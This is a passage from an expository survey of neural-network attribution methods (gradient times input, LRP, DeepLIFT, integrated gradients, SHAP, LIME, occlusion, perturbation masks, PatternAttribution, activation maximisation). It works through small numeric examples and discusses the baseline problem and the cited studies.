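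The dispute also concerns the tests that scramble a network's weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises these tests, but the rank-one theorem doesn't depend on them. In a 2019 overview, Montavon and others recommend choosing rules by inspecting the layers and asking users what kind of explanation they understand best. This may be sensible, but a user's preference cannot show that a heatmap is faithful.

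### Attempts at a new foundation

Recent theoretical work has mostly looked for a different justification for the rules. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) keeps the Taylor expansion but uses it to rewrite the scores of existing methods, including deep Taylor and LRP, in a common form. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that heatmaps from altered backward passes represent the input information a network used, not a score for each input. If so, it matters much less whether the heatmap values add up to f(x).

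The choice of root has remained open. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) still lists the root point and the treatment of the bias as the two main design choices in deep Taylor decomposition. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) drops the root and derives LRP from an optimisation problem with conservation as an explicit constraint. The solution is the way of passing relevance down that is closest to a reference flow, measured by relative entropy, while conserving relevance. Each propagation rule corresponds to a choice of reference. The problem has a definite solution for a given reference, but different references still give different heatmaps.

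## How did gradient methods come to add up to the prediction?

Multiplying each input's slope by its value turns the gradient into a set of scores that, in some networks, add up to the prediction. This method, gradient times input, gives feature i the score

Ri = xi × ∂f/∂xi

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just a Black Box* that multiplying each input by its gradient substantially improved saliency maps. In the example network, the gradient at (3, 1) is (3, −3), so the scores are (9, −3), which add up to the output of 6.

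The sum is exact in any ReLU network without biases. At a given input, each unit either passes on its weighted sum unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so

f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + …

with no constant term, because there are no biases to supply one. The slopes of this expression are the wi, so the products xi × ∂f/∂xi are its terms and must add up to f(x). For the example network around (3, 1), this expression is 3x1 − 3x2. With biases, a constant is left over, and the scores miss the output by that amount.

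The maps are also sharper than gradient maps, but Ancona and colleagues note that how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph is unclear. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, tested this by adding noise to handwritten digits. Without noise the maps were crisp, partly because blank pixels scored zero. As the noise increased, these maps got worse, while the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable.

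### The same scores as LRP

The basic LRP rule also gives (9, −3), and this is no coincidence. In the example network, a hidden unit's relevance is its activation times the slope of the output with respect to it, Rj = hj × ∂f/∂hj. The basic rule divides by the unit's sum, which equals hj when the unit is on, so hj cancels:

(xi wij / hj) × hj × ∂f/∂hj = xi wij × ∂f/∂hj

By the chain rule, summing these messages over the hidden units gives xi times the slope of f with respect to xi. This has the same form as the relevance in the layer above, so the same argument applies to each layer below, for any number of layers.

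Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the ε-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in piecewise linear networks, and Kindermans and colleagues proved it for networks with ReLUs and max-pooling. Both proofs require the rule's denominator to include the bias and ε to be negligible. The propagation must also start from the class score before any softmax. The equivalence doesn't cover the alpha-beta and z-plus rules, which treat positive and negative terms differently.

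Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other nonlinear functions by showing that the basic rule is always a chain rule in which the ratio φ(z)/z replaces the slope of each function φ. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For the logistic function they can differ greatly, because its output is 0.5 when z is zero. At z = 0.01 the slope is about 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. In their tests on digits, LRP failed to give meaningful maps for networks with logistic units.

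### A coarser product: Grad-CAM

One can also multiply slopes by activations higher up in the network. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and others introduced in 2016, does this at the last convolutional layer. It averages the slope of the class score over all positions in a feature map, which gives one weight ak per map, and then adds up the weighted maps Ak:

heatmap = max(0, Σ ak Ak)

ResNet-50 averages over positions just before its final linear layer, so the slope is the same at every position in a map. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the heatmap therefore adds up to the class score minus the bias. But the network's last grid is coarse, so the heatmap has only 49 values for a whole photograph. Selvaraju and others tried to restore the detail by multiplying the heatmap by a guided backpropagation map. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017),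 Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje object that the product inherits the faults of guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals.

### When the slope is zero

A network's score may stop rising once there is enough evidence. A simple example is g = min(1, x1 + x2), which a network with a single ReLU can compute as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, so a small change to either leaves the output at 1. Both slopes are therefore zero, and gradient times input gives (0, 0), which leaves the whole score of 1 attributed to the output bias. Removing one input at a time also gives each input zero, because the other keeps the output at 1.

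Baehrens and colleagues had encountered this saturation problem in the middle of a cluster of examples. A slope describes the function only near the input, but the evidence had its effect between (0, 0) and the point where the function became flat. Two methods recover that effect by comparing the input with a baseline x′.

The first is DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016 and revised a year later. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records the change in every unit. Where backpropagation would use the slope of a nonlinear function φ, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the ratio of the two changes:

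m = (φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′)

It combines these multipliers with the weights by the usual chain rule and multiplies the result by xi − x′i. For g, moving from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so m = 1/2. Both weights on each path are −1, so each input's score is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) × 1 = 0.5. The scores add up to g(x) − g(x′) = 1.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in scores at thresholds. When the input to a ReLU with a bias of −10 rises just past 10, the output is still close to zero, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to about 10 for the input and from 0 to −10 for the bias. DeepLIFT's score for the input rises smoothly from zero with the output.

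### Averaging the slope along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moved the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and averaged the gradient on the way. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the score

Ri = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi dα

where α runs from 0 to 1 and the slope is taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). At each point, the slopes times the distances xi − x′i add up to the rate at which f changes along the line. Adding up that rate over the whole line gives f(x) − f(x′), which is therefore the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. For g, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each input scores 0.5, as in DeepLIFT.

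In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. In a network with one hidden layer, the two methods agree exactly, because each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so its average slope is the ratio DeepLIFT uses. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT multiplies average slopes from different layers, which generally gives a different result from averaging the products of the slopes. Ancona and colleagues still found a very high correlation between the two methods, except in networks that multiply signals.

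With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give (9, −3) again for the example network. The network has no biases, so scaling the input down towards (0, 0) scales every sum by the same factor. No unit switches on or off, and the slopes stay constant.

Such scores helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

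### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and his co-authors argued for their method from axioms because they thought experiments couldn't distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. Under their first axiom, sensitivity, a feature must get a non-zero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the outputs differ. The gradient fails this wherever the function is flat. Under their second, implementation invariance, two networks with the same output for every input must get the same explanations.

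They tested the second axiom on these two networks:

A = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

B = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, because its multipliers depend on where the network subtracts the 1. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different attributions, but this depends on how LRP handles the bias. With the bias in the denominator, the basic LRP rule gives (3, −1) for both networks, because it equals gradient times input and the gradient depends only on the function.

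Path methods add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two more axioms. One of these gives a score of zero to any variable the function ignores. The other, linearity, requires the scores for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Among path methods, only the one that follows a straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have equal values.

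The axioms rule out some methods, but the uniqueness holds only if one has to choose a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, as the Shapley value does. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, among those that satisfy implementation invariance.

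### Sharing credit among players

The Shapley value, from 1953, is a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and credit each with the change in earnings when they join. The credit depends on the order, so the rule averages over all orders. To explain a prediction, one treats the inputs as players and the output as the earnings. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and there are M inputs, then

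φi = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S without i, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

If absent inputs in the example network are set to zero, the output is 0 with no inputs, 9 with x1 = 3 alone, 1 with x2 = 1 alone and 6 with both. If x1 is added first, it gets 9 and x2 gets −3. If x2 is added first, it gets 1 and x1 gets 5. The averages, 7 for x1 and −1 for x2, are the Shapley values. The alpha-beta rule gave the same numbers at this point, but only by coincidence. At (4, 1) it would give (12, −3), while the Shapley values are (10, −1).

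Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (3, 1), where both hidden units are always on. The Shapley value uses the two routes along the sides of the rectangle, one of which passes through (0, 1), where the second unit is off and x2 raises the output.

| Method, zero baseline | f at (3, 1) | min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 9 and −3 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
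| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 9 and −3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 and −3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 7 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 7 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last column shows a function that needs both inputs. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, which limits the output, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues considered the integrated gradients answer misleading, and added the RevealCancel rule to DeepLIFT in 2017. The rule computes Shapley values inside each neuron, treating the positive and negative contributions to the neuron's sum as two players.

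They tested the rules on simulated DNA, in which they had inserted short patterns that two proteins bind to. This let them check the explanations against the letters they had inserted. In one task, the network had to recognise sequences containing both patterns. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the two, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is less common in practice than the small examples imply.

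### From games to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, based their black-box method on the Shapley value from game theory. They had to sample because 20 features form more than a million sets.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several existing methods have something in common with this one. DeepLIFT, LRP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) and three methods based on the Shapley value all explain a prediction by a sum

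φ0 + φ1z1 + φ2z2 + …

where zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties. The sum must equal the prediction when everything is present, and a missing feature must score zero. The third property, consistency, states that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

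SHAP values define the output for a set S of features as the average prediction over inputs that share the known values in S. That average is hard to compute, so SHAP methods usually fill in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. One algorithm, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the scores at once with a weighted linear regression over sampled combinations of features. Another, Deep SHAP, passes Shapley values for small parts of a network backward, in the manner of DeepLIFT.

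Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two short stories. In one, three men scored 5, 4 and 0, and the best score set their joint earnings at 5 dollars. The Shapley value gives them 3, 2 and 0 dollars. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with DeepLIFT or LIME. This suggests that the Shapley value matches a common sense of fairness in small games, but it is hardly evidence about networks with thousands of inputs.

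The uniqueness theorem also takes the outputs v(S) as given, but they can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a model computes f = x1 and ignores x2, but in the data the two are both 1 or both −1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), knowing either input is enough to know the output, so SHAP's definition gives each a score of 0.5. Filling in the missing input independently of the known one gives scores of (1, 0). The equal scores describe what the inputs reveal about the prediction, while (1, 0) describes what the model uses and is therefore the better choice for faithfulness to the model.

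### Which baseline?

The most serious objection to all these methods is that someone has to decide what a missing input looks like, and the example network shows how much can depend on that decision.

| Baseline | f at the baseline | Integrated gradients at (3, 1) | Shapley value at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 9 and −3 | 7 and −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 1.67 and 0.33 | 2 and 0 |

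Every pair adds up to 6 minus the baseline's score, but under integrated gradients the score for x2 is first negative, then zero, then slightly positive. With (1, 1) as the baseline, x2 scores zero only because its value equals the baseline value. Similarly, a black baseline gives every black pixel in a photograph a score of zero, even if the network is recognising a black cat.

Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule have this problem too, because they implicitly use a zero baseline. An explicit baseline at least removes the dependence on units. In the earlier temperature example, a baseline of 15 degrees Celsius gives the temperature a contribution of 2.5 whether the model uses Celsius or kelvins.

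Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score isn't enough, because one could alter a photograph imperceptibly until its score for a class is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the explanation would show traces of the alteration. Noise would meet both requirements as well as a black image does. Ancona and colleagues add that any baseline is also a possible input, so a network cannot distinguish a missing pixel from one that actually has the baseline value.

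*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological". Besides the problem with dark pixels, the first part of the path from zero runs through images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the network's slopes. The average input is closer to the data but can still be unusual. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point about physical systems, whose average state may never occur. Its test system is a simplified model of convection with three variables. With the average state as the baseline, all three seem to matter little near the centre of the system's range, as expected from the formula, since the inputs there are close to the baseline.

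A common remedy is to average over many baselines. Shrikumar and colleagues had already averaged DeepLIFT scores over shuffled copies of a DNA sequence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several baselines for images and the assumptions behind each. *FRInGe* (2026) lists further remedies, including Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. For the three baselines in the table, the average is (4.89, −0.89), which adds up to 4, or 6 minus the average baseline score of 2. Averaging reduces the influence of any single baseline, but someone still has to choose which baselines to include.

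Other researchers kept the baseline and changed the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the least important pixels first, which reduces noise outside the object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared methods on 500 ImageNet photographs. On its measure (higher is better), ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with an average one and 0.30 with a blurred one, so changing the baseline from black to blurred nearly doubled the score. The new method scored between 0.31 and 0.35 across the three baselines, but its developers ran the test themselves, on one network.

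In some applications, the question determines the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For tissue slides with a tumour, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes its baseline from slides without one, so the scores show what distinguishes the two classes. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecules, uses networks that detect known patterns and find none in an all-zero input, so a zero baseline does represent absence. Neither justification is usually available for photographs.

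We can't simply test which choice is best either, because many tests remove the highest-scoring pixels and have to replace them with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the replacement affects which methods score best, even for a linear model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the methods that get the best possible score when the test replaces pixels with zeros, but different methods score best when it uses uniform noise.

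## Can an explanation be found by perturbing inputs or solving an optimisation problem?

Perturbation methods change the input and observe how the output responds. The simplest ones need no gradients and no access to the layers, so they work for any predictor one can run. But they have to run it many times, and the baseline problem arises again, because something has to replace the parts of the input they remove.

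### Covering part of the picture

To test whether their network recognised objects or relied on the surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a method now known as occlusion. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable class. They also found that the strongest activation inside a network need not be what decides the classification. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

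In the example network at (3, 1), with zero as the replacement, the occlusion scores are 5 and −3, which add up to 2 instead of 6. Both scores are correct, but removing each input separately misses their interaction, in which x2 lowers the output by 3 when x1 is present and raises it by 1 when x1 is absent.

They also miss redundant evidence, so both inputs of min(1, x1 + x2) score zero at (1, 1). A square large enough to cover both would reveal their effect but could not divide it between them, so an occlusion map depends on the size of the square. It also depends on what fills the square. Zhou and others used random pixel values instead of grey, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

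### Averaging over plausible replacements

In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed treating a removed feature as unknown instead of fixing it at one value. Their method, prediction difference analysis, averages the probability of class c over the values v that the feature could take:

p(c | x without xi) = Σ p(v) × p(c | x with xi = v)

where p(v) is the frequency of v in the data. The feature's score is the drop in the log-odds, log2(p / (1 − p)), from the original prediction to this average. On this scale, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.9 counts for slightly more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

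In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to photographs. A pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so replacing it with a value drawn independently of them can produce a speck that no real photograph would contain. Zintgraf and colleagues instead removed patches of 10 × 10 pixels and drew replacements from a normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels. Each pixel's score was the average score of all the patches that contained it. The resulting maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with independent draws.

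They also compared maps of class scores with maps of probabilities. For a photograph of an elephant, the network's top three classes were all types of elephant. The score maps for these classes looked much alike, but the probability maps differed and showed that the network had used the ears to tell the types apart.

Realistic replacements have a drawback, since a pixel scores highly only if it affects the prediction and can't be predicted from its neighbours. In the earlier example of a model that computes f = x1 while x2 always equals x1, the only plausible replacement for x1 given x2 is the original value. Both inputs then score zero, although the model depends entirely on x1. Drawing x1 independently of x2 would give it a non-zero score, but only by running the model on combinations that never occur.

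The method is also slow. Zintgraf and colleagues averaged 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image on the three networks they tested, even though they drew only ten replacements per patch.

### Fitting a linear model around one prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many parts of the input at once and uses regression to separate their effects. It first divides an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, or a text into words. A mask z then records which parts are present (1) and which are absent (0). LIME greys out the absent superpixels, runs the predictor on thousands of random masks, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

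Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) decreases with the distance D between the perturbed input and the original. The penalty Ω keeps g simple, in practice by limiting a linear model to at most K non-zero coefficients, which are the explanation.

The example network has only four masks, so the regression can be done by hand, with zero standing for absence. If all four masks have equal weight, the best linear model is 1 + 7z1 − z2. The table also shows the fit when each removal halves a mask's weight, and the limiting fit when more distant masks have almost no weight.

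| Inputs kept | Network output | Equal weights | Weight halves per removal | Nearest masks dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 7 | 6.44 | 6 |
| x1 only | 9 | 8 | 8.11 | 9 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1.78 | 4 |
| Coefficients of x1 and x2 | | 7 and −1 | 6.33 and −1.67 | 5 and −3 |

With equal weights, the coefficients match the Shapley values, and in the limit they match the occlusion scores. The width σ therefore affects what the scores measure as well as how accurate they are. None of the linear models fits all four outputs, because a linear model cannot represent the interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a highly nonlinear predictor may have no faithful linear explanation even near one input, and suggest reporting how well g fits the sampled masks.

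LIME's scores can also change from run to run because it samples only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, which number about 10¹⁵ for fifty superpixels. If a run on the example network missed the mask that keeps neither input, a linear model would fit the other three exactly, with coefficients of 5 and −3. If it missed the mask that keeps both, the coefficients would be 9 and 1, so x2's score would change sign. Real runs use far more masks than coefficients, so their scores should vary much less, but superpixels with similar scores may still swap ranks. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights masks by proximity. But the weighting also leaves fewer masks with much influence on the fit, so it seems safer to repeat the run with new masks and compare the scores.

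More masks would help, but computing the explanation would take longer. Explaining one prediction took under 3 seconds for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples, and about 10 minutes for a large image network.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words, while the Parzen window method of Baehrens and colleagues found far fewer. This is good evidence that LIME works on text, where a review with a few words missing is still much like a normal review. The result may not carry over to images, because a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data.

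In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Some of the change may come from looking twice, but the explanations probably helped. LIME could reveal this fault because snow occupies particular superpixels. As the researchers point out, it could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

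### Searching for the smallest mask

Instead of sampling masks, one can search for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that destroys the class score. Their mask gives each pixel u a value mu between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and they minimise

λ Σ (1 − mu) + fc(image perturbed by m)

where fc is the score for class c and λ is the price of deleting a pixel. They also describe the reverse problem, which is to find the smallest region that preserves the score. Deleting a pixel can mean replacing it with a constant colour, adding noise or blurring it, and they mostly use blur.

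In the example network at (3, 1), with zero as the replacement and λ = 2, the best mask deletes x1 and keeps x2, which leaves a score of 1. With λ = 0.5 it also deletes x2, because x2 supports the output once x1 is gone. The mask marks a region whose removal matters, and λ affects the size of that region, but the mask doesn't divide the score among the inputs.

A joint search can find redundant evidence that occlusion misses. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the best deletion mask removes both inputs if λ is below 0.5. For preservation, keeping either input alone is as good as keeping half of each, so the starting point may determine which explanation the search returns.

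Fong and Vedaldi search by gradient descent, so the predictor must be differentiable even though they treat it as a black box. In this example, gradient descent from the full image would get stuck because the slopes there are zero. Their search starts from a circular mask that already removes 99% of the score, which should help with such flat regions. It takes 300 steps, compared with the 5,000 samples they cite for LIME.

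Each mask describes an actual edit to the image, so one can check it directly. For a picture that a network had labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon reduced the score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some training pictures for that class, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, contrastive excitation backprop (the version that subtracts a map for the opposite class) highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

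### Inputs the network has never seen

A perturbed input may be so unlike the training data that we learn little about the network's normal behaviour from its response. Suppose x1 was always at least twice x2 during training. On all such inputs, the example network gives the same output as the linear model 3x1 − 3x2. Setting x1 to zero at (3, 1) produces (0, 1), which is outside that range. There the network outputs 1 and the linear model outputs −3. The occlusion score for x1 is therefore 5 for the network and 9 for the linear model, although the two agree on all realistic inputs.

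An optimiser makes this worse because it searches for inputs that produce a low score. Fong and Vedaldi found that their first masks exploited quirks of the network instead of deleting the object. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky but left the pole intact. Constant colours and noise caused more of these artefacts than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts.

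They used two remedies. The first shifts the mask randomly by a few pixels at each step, so that it cannot rely on an exact alignment with the image. The second forces the mask to be smooth, by computing it on a coarse 28 × 28 grid and penalising differences between neighbouring values:

λ1 Σ (1 − mu) + λ2 Σ |∇mu|^β + average over shifts of fc(perturbed image)

where ∇mu measures how quickly the mask changes at pixel u, and β is a constant that they set to 3.

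To check the result, Fong and Vedaldi simplified the masks for 5,000 images and applied them with all three kinds of perturbation. The scores fell quickly each time, even though the masks had been learned with only one kind. This suggests that the masks mark regions that matter, not just patterns that happen to fool the network. Because of the smoothing, the method failed to highlight very small objects. In a test of whether a map's highest point falls on the right object, the masks succeeded 37% of the time, while simple occlusion with a blurred circle succeeded 45% of the time. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the masks to do best on this test, because a minimal mask may cover only part of an object.

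Blurring doesn't fully answer the objection either, because a photograph with one blurred region is still unusual. The conditional draws of Zintgraf and colleagues come closer to real photographs, but they hide a network's reliance on anything that can be predicted from the surrounding pixels.

### Learning the signal from data

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, used optimisation differently, to learn from data which part of each neuron's input carries information about its output. They start with a linear model. Suppose a quantity y and some unrelated noise ε produce the data:

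x = y(1, 0) + ε(1, 1)

so that x1 = y + ε and x2 = ε. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly, since x1 − x2 = y. As in Hansen and Rieger's example of the two voxels, the second input only serves to cancel the noise, which Kindermans and colleagues call the distractor, yet its weight is as large as the first input's.

If y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. Gradient times input gives the scores (2.5, −2), as do occlusion and LIME if they represent a missing input by zero. If ε rises to 20, the scores become (20.5, −20) and the output stays at 0.5. The scores still add up to the output, but they mostly reflect noise that the model removes.

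Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) had already analysed this case in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In brain recordings, the distractor might be a heartbeat that two sensors pick up. They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A linear model's weights are filters, but brain researchers often read them as patterns. In one of their examples, the best classifier gave an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might operate in the wrong place.

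For a model with a single output, they convert the filter into a pattern with a covariance:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the example, x1 varies with y and x2 doesn't, so a = (1, 0). The estimated signal is the pattern a times the output, which is (0.5, 0). Multiplying the signal by the weights gives relevance scores of 0.5 and 0. These also add up to the output, and they no longer depend on the noise.

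Kindermans and colleagues extended this to every neuron in a network. A ReLU discards negative sums, so a neuron's weights need to cancel distractors only for inputs that activate it. They therefore estimated separate patterns for positive and negative sums. PatternNet produces a picture of the signal by running the backward pass with the positive-sum patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution produces a heatmap by multiplying each weight by its pattern entry in the backward pass.

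PatternAttribution is also a way to choose the root point in deep Taylor decomposition. Subtracting the signal (0.5, 0) from the input (2.5, 2) leaves the estimated distractor (2, 2), where the output is zero. This distractor is the root point, and PatternAttribution estimates it from data instead of using a rule about which values are allowed. Infinitely many divisions into signal and distractor would give the right output. Kindermans and colleagues therefore also require that the distractor not vary with the output, but more than one division still meets both conditions.

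They tested the patterns on VGG-16 by subtracting each neuron's estimated signal from its input and measuring how well the remainder still predicted its output. In the upper layers, using the weights as the signal direction was barely better than using a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more of the information. When they replaced image patches in order of relevance, the network's confidence fell fastest when the PatternAttribution heatmaps set the order. A version with a single pattern per neuron solves the linear example exactly but did poorly in this test, so getting the linear case right may be necessary for a good explanation but isn't sufficient. The patterns took three to four hours to compute on four graphics processors, but each explanation then needs only one backward pass.

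### Should the noise channel score zero?

Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that suppressors refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. This is a problem for LIME, whose explanations are the coefficients of a linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes converting those coefficients into a pattern too.

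*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects to any method that gives suppressors a non-zero score, since these variables have no statistical association with the target. Changing a suppressor would alter the prediction but not the target. But the linear model does use x2, since raising it by 1 lowers the output by 1. A score of zero for x2 would therefore be unfaithful to the model.

The better answer depends on whether one is studying the model or the world. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, and a model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. Sex then affects the model's output even if the disease is equally common in men and women. A researcher looking for signs of the disease would want sex to score zero, but a hospital checking what the model relies on would need to know that it uses sex.

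## What can be learned about the model itself, beyond one prediction?

A hospital could study many patients' heatmaps and still not know what its model has learned in general. Researchers can instead study the model's units and layers directly, and were doing so before they made heatmaps. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, recalls that a well-known 1986 paper on backpropagation examined the weights of a network that recognised symmetrical rows of pixels. The paper concluded that the network had learned a correct method that a person could follow. Researchers need less direct methods for networks with millions of weights.

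### The input that maximises a unit

Activation maximisation searches for the input that produces the highest activation in a chosen unit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, keep the weights fixed and look for

x* = argmax h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the unit's weighted sum and ρ is the average length (norm) of the examples in the data set. Without the constraint, one could often raise h just by making every pixel value larger. The search starts from random pixels, moves the image a small step along the gradient, rescales it to length ρ, and repeats.

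For a unit in the first hidden layer, the result is a scaled copy of the unit's weights. Deeper units can have several local maxima. In the example network, the output has two local maxima among inputs of the same length as (3, 1). A search from (3, 1) ends at about (1.41, −2.83), where the score is 14.1. A search from (1, 3) ends at about (2.24, 2.24), where the score is 4.5 and the second hidden unit is off. The first maximum has a negative x2, which may never occur in the data.

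Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits or small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They suggested either that they had been consistently lucky or that the activation of units in these networks tends to have a single peak. Their images were at most 28 × 28 pixels, so the result is weak evidence about networks for full-size photographs.

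### What the image prior contributes

With photographs, the plain search mostly returns noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the results as a kind of optical illusion for the network, full of fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Most later work therefore adds a prior, meaning a preference for certain kinds of image. Montavon and colleagues start with a penalty on the size of the input:

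log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²

where p(c | x) is the network's probability for class c. This gives mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. If log p(x) replaces the penalty, where p(x) is a model of how likely an image is, then by Bayes' rule the objective equals log p(x | c) plus a constant. The answer is then the most likely image of the class, as far as both models are accurate.

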